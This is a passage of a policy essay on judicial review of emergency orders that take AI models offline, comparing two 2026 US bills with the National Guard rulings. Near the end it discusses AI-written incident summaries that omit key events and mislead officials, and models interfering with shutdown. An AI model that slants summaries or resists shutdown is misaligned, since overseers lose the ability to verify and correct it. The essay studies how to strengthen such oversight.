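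A court that settles a trigger's meaning in one case can also create problems for the next. Kavanaugh imagined a mob about to storm a courthouse in Philadelphia, with too few police officers to stop it and the army too far away. He thought that, under the Court's reading, the president presumably could not use this trigger to call in the National Guard. He also suspected that presidents would use the army more instead. Just Security reports that legal scholars saw two other routes still open, the Insurrection Act and a claim of inherent constitutional power, although the Court's reasoning makes both harder to use.

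### Is the review only a form?

Adrian Vermeule, a professor at Harvard Law School, argued in "Our Schmittian Administrative Law" (2009) that judges cannot hold the executive to the law in an emergency. Judicial review of government agencies depends on loose standards, such as whether a decision was "arbitrary" or whether an agency had "good cause" to skip a procedure. Judges can apply these standards more leniently in a crisis without any change to the statute. Vermeule thinks that they then review the government's actions only for show and rule in its favor. He doubts that legislators can prevent this with tighter standards. Like Schmitt, who argued that nobody can anticipate an extreme emergency, he thinks legislators cannot foresee emergencies well enough to write such standards, and that judges would not enforce them anyway.

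Vermeule calls the result a "grey hole", a term he took from David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto. The government faces no legal limits in a black hole, while in a grey hole it faces limits so weak that it can do almost as it pleases. Dyzenhaus introduced the term to criticise such arrangements. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argued that grey holes are worse than black ones because they make unconstrained power look lawful.

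Dyzenhaus admires judges such as Lord Atkin, who dissented alone in the British case of *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941). A wartime regulation let the Home Secretary detain people if he had "reasonable cause to believe" that they had hostile origins or associations. The other judges held that he only had to think he had reasonable cause. Atkin replied that "if A has a broken ankle" does not mean "if A thinks that he has a broken ankle". The regulation already contained a standard the judges could have applied, and they chose not to. Dyzenhaus concludes that grey holes are not inevitable. He argues that a government that claims legal authority for its actions accepts a duty to justify them, and that where ordinary courts cannot handle secret evidence, legislators can create special tribunals that can. He concedes that this may go wrong, and that each round of review may be less demanding than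 the last.

The rulings of 2025 give each of them some support. Judges applied the same loose test to Los Angeles and Portland and reached different results, apparently because the facts were different, which suggests that the test has some content. But Immergut and two appeal judges disagreed about the same evidence from Portland, as Vermeule would expect. In Chicago, the courts stopped a deployment that the president insisted was urgent. Vermeule could say that the judges did not believe there was a real emergency and would have given way if they had. He may be right, but if he can explain every ruling against the government this way, no ruling could count against his view.

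Vermeule seems right that judges can apply a vague standard strictly or loosely, but he seems wrong to assume that they will always apply it loosely in a crisis. His argument is most worrying where the evidence is technical or secret, as it usually will be for an AI model. It is weakest where a trigger uses words like "regular forces" that judges can interpret without deferring to anyone.

### Review under the two bills

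The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the type of standard that worries Vermeule. A court could set aside a final order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. The AI Kill Switch Act does not specify a standard at all. The bills differ in other ways too:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears the first challenge | The Homeland Security Secretary | The Commerce Secretary, or an officer whom the Secretary chooses |
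| Time allowed for an answer | 5 days, after which silence counts as refusal | 30 days |
| Whether the challenge suspends the order | No | No |
| When a court can review the finding | On a petition filed within 60 days of the order | Only once there is a final order |
| When the order expires | No date | After 45 days if provisional, or 90 if final (renewable on a new finding) |

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary who finds a covered incident also gives the order and hears the developer's petition against it. The developer has 48 hours to petition. The rule that treats the Secretary's silence as a refusal mainly lets the Secretary refuse without giving a reason. It does little to protect the developer from delay, because nothing in the text makes the developer wait for an answer before going to court. The Secretary does not have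 to give the developer written reasons for the original finding either. The bill requires a report to Congress that covers the finding but sets no deadline for it.

The missing expiry date would be hard to fix by copying the FRONTIER Act. A covered incident is a past event, so if the Secretary had to make a new finding every 90 days, she or he could simply repeat the original one. For renewal to have any force, the drafters would have to add a second condition, such as that the system is still dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's trigger already concerns a present danger, and each renewal requires a finding based on the facts at that time, though the Act doesn't limit the number of renewals.

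The FRONTIER Act's weak point is its provisional orders, the initial ones that need no full finding. No court may review one until there is a final order, unless the developer claims that the Act itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse after 45 days and never issues a final one, no court will decide whether there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary also does not have to publish a provisional order, although committees of Congress get a copy within three days.

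The Secretary may not issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are "materially different", and the Secretary is the first to judge whether they are. The bar on judicial review seems to cover the second order too. But another clause makes a restriction unenforceable if the government did not follow the Act, and lets the developer sue. A judge would have to decide which clause prevails, but the sponsors could settle the matter now by adding one sentence.

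At the developer's hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan presents this as a safeguard, but does not mention that the Secretary, or someone the Secretary has picked, also decides whether the burden has been met. The hearing is still useful because the developer gets to see all the information the Secretary relied on, and if the hearing officer admits that the evidence is thin, the court can quote that later. In court, however, the burden shifts to the developer, who has to show that the order was arbitrary or unlawful.

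The FRONTIER Act ends the power sooner, and the AI Kill Switch Act lets the developer reach an independent court sooner. There is little reason a law should not do both. Judges can act quickly when they have to. The Ninth Circuit ruled on the Los Angeles deployment twelve days after the president called out the Guard, though that ruling was preliminary, and a dispute about an AI model may involve harder evidence. But both bills keep the order in force during a challenge, so early review would not leave the public exposed while the court decided.

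That choice may matter more than the standard of review. Law Dork notes that the Supreme Court took over two months to answer the government's request for immediate relief in the Illinois case. A lower court's order kept the troops out of Chicago in the meantime, so the delay hurt the government. Under either AI bill, the same delay would hurt the developer, which would be without its model for those two months.

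### A finder who cannot use the power

The United States once had an emergency trigger that required one official to find that the condition was met before another could act. Under the Militia Act of 1792, the president could not call out the militia against people who obstructed federal law until a federal judge had notified him that they were too strong for the ordinary courts and marshals. In the summer of 1794, farmers in western Pennsylvania violently resisted a tax on whiskey. Justice James Wilson gave the notice on 4 August, and President Washington issued his proclamation three days later. Congress dropped the requirement in the Act of 1795, which Mott later challenged.

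Under this design, the interpreter does not also decide what to do. Washington could not act until Wilson had made the finding, and Wilson had no power to call out soldiers himself. This requirement seems to have delayed the response by a few days at most. It is less clear how much it checked Washington, because Wilson's notice largely repeated the words of the statute and was based on evidence the administration had given him.

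The FRONTIER Act comes close to having separate finders. The outside assessors whom the largest developers must hire would have 72 hours to refer a dangerous model to the Commerce Secretary. But the Secretary may ignore a referral and may act without one. Requiring the Under Secretary for AI Security to agree, rather than just advise, would add little independence, because the Secretary appoints that official.

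A stronger version would let the Secretary order a three-day pause that would lapse unless an independent panel found that the trigger had been met. The pause would start as fast as it does now. The panel would need staff on call and access to the model, and its members could not be on the developer's payroll. Anyone who wanted to control the decision would also have reason to try to capture the panel. *Bowsher v. Synar* depended on who could remove the official who calculated the budget cuts, and the same question would arise about the panel's members.

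### Reasons, examples and doubt

Other designs do not remove a premise by themselves, but they make it easier for a court to overturn a finding, which makes the interpreter's final say less secure.

Written reasons are the most familiar check. Kavanaugh could see that the president had answered the wrong question only because there was a determination to compare with the statute. Reasons need not delay an order, since an official can act at noon and write them by the following evening. But a capable lawyer, or a language model, can write plausible reasons for almost any finding. A statute could make this harder by requiring the official to set out the strongest evidence against the finding, and to state separately what happened, what the disputed words mean and why the facts fit them. A judge who has to defer on whether the facts fit could still correct a mistake about what the words mean.

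A legislature could also attach an annex of sample cases to the trigger. The annex might provide that the breach of Hugging Face would count as a loss of control and that a model finishing a batch of hospital records would not count as interfering with a shutdown. A court could then compare a finding with these cases, which would be firmer guidance than the word "goal". The annex would not slow the response in an emergency, though officials might need months beforehand to agree on the cases and would have to add more as AI develops. Ideally, they would agree before anyone knows whose model will be next. Any lawyer could use Cicero's argument about Rome's treaties to claim that unlisted cases are excluded, so the annex should state that a case is not excluded merely because it is missing from the list.

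The last design is a rule for handling doubt about the facts. Developers act on what they "cannot rule out". Letting a minister do the same for months would give the minister far too much power, but it is reasonable for a few days. A statute could therefore resolve factual doubts in favour of an order for the first three days, then require the minister to show that the trigger had probably been met. This would not delay the initial order, but the government may have to lift an order on a dangerous model because the evidence came late.

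Doubts about meaning call for a different rule. Waiting will not produce more evidence about what "interference" means, so there is less reason to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, even on the first day. The statute could adopt the narrower reading until a court or the legislature chooses the wider one. To limit the judgement needed to decide whether a reading is doubtful, the statute could, for example, have ten officials read the file separately and treat the minister's reading as doubtful if at least three reject it. Choosing the officials would still take a good deal of judgement.

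### Who checks the checkers?

Every check described so far requires someone to interpret the trigger, or the rule about reviewing it. If the minister needs a court to review their decisions because ministers misjudge cases, the court seems to need another court to review its decisions for the same reason, and so on without end.

The objection is not decisive, because a check that involves judgement can still be useful if it reduces mistakes. Suppose a minister gets 20 findings in 100 wrong, and a court reverses 60 per cent of the wrong findings and 5 per cent of the right ones. The court leaves 8 wrong findings in place and makes 4 of the 80 right ones wrong, so 12 of the 100 cases end up wrong. If a second court of the same quality reviews all 100 results, about 9 end up wrong, and a third court brings this down to about 8. No number of further courts would get it much below 8, because each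 one introduces a few mistakes of its own.

On these figures, the first check provides most of the benefit, and a government has no reason to keep adding checks indefinitely. The calculation assumes that courts err independently and that each case has a right answer. Where two findings both fit inside the frame, a second court may do no more than replace one permissible choice with another.

Story's fear that every militiaman would judge the invasion for himself is a better objection to adding more checkers. If five bodies could each suspend an order to take a model offline, the government often couldn't stop a dangerous model. But only one court needs that power. Assessors, members of Congress, journalists and the developer's own engineers can be limited to giving that court reasons to look again, so adding more of them would not delay the shutdown.

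### Checking a summary

A checker who never sees the evidence may not reduce mistakes. An AI incident could produce millions of lines of logs, and a minister or judge will probably read a summary written by another AI system. If the summary leaves out something crucial, the minister, the panel and the court can all reach the wrong conclusion even if their reasoning is sound.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes a verification gap, in which an official still signs the decision but real control has moved to whatever selects the records and drafts the options. In one of Niu's examples from imperial China, Tang court eunuchs began by carrying military messages for the emperor and ended up choosing which reports reached him first. They did not need to forge anything, and the emperor remained formally in charge. Similarly, an official may find it easier to approve a well-written draft than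 to reconstruct the evidence behind it. Whoever controls the draft is then closer to being the interpreter than the official is.

Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suspects that such governments deal with failures quietly, but they may also have fewer failures. The historical examples show more clearly how control can shift, but not how often it will.

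Neither bill deals with this problem. The FRONTIER Act entitles the developer to the information on which the Secretary "relied", so the developer may get only a summary if the Secretary relied on one. The AI Kill Switch Act makes the developer preserve the model's weights and records of what the model did. It also requires the Secretary to carry out an audit or other forensic review to verify that the developer has obeyed the order, but nobody has to use those records to verify the finding.

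An obvious remedy is to make the checker compare a sample of the original records with the summary. How well this works depends on what is wrong with the summary. Suppose the records cover 500 events and the checker picks 50 at random. If the summary gets a tenth of the events wrong, the checker is almost certain to notice. But if the summary's only fault is omitting one crucial event, the sample has only a one in ten chance of including it.

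To find a single omission in a summary, an official needs help from someone who knows where to look and has a reason to. If the summary exaggerates the danger, the developer will usually supply the missing records, since it has them and wants its model back. If the summary understates the danger, the developer may say nothing, and the official will need an outside assessor with direct access to the logs or an employee who can safely report what is missing. The model under suspicion, or a closely related model, should not write the summary. A government could also test officials by occasionally giving them summaries with known omissions and counting how many they catch, as airports test their staff with fake weapons.
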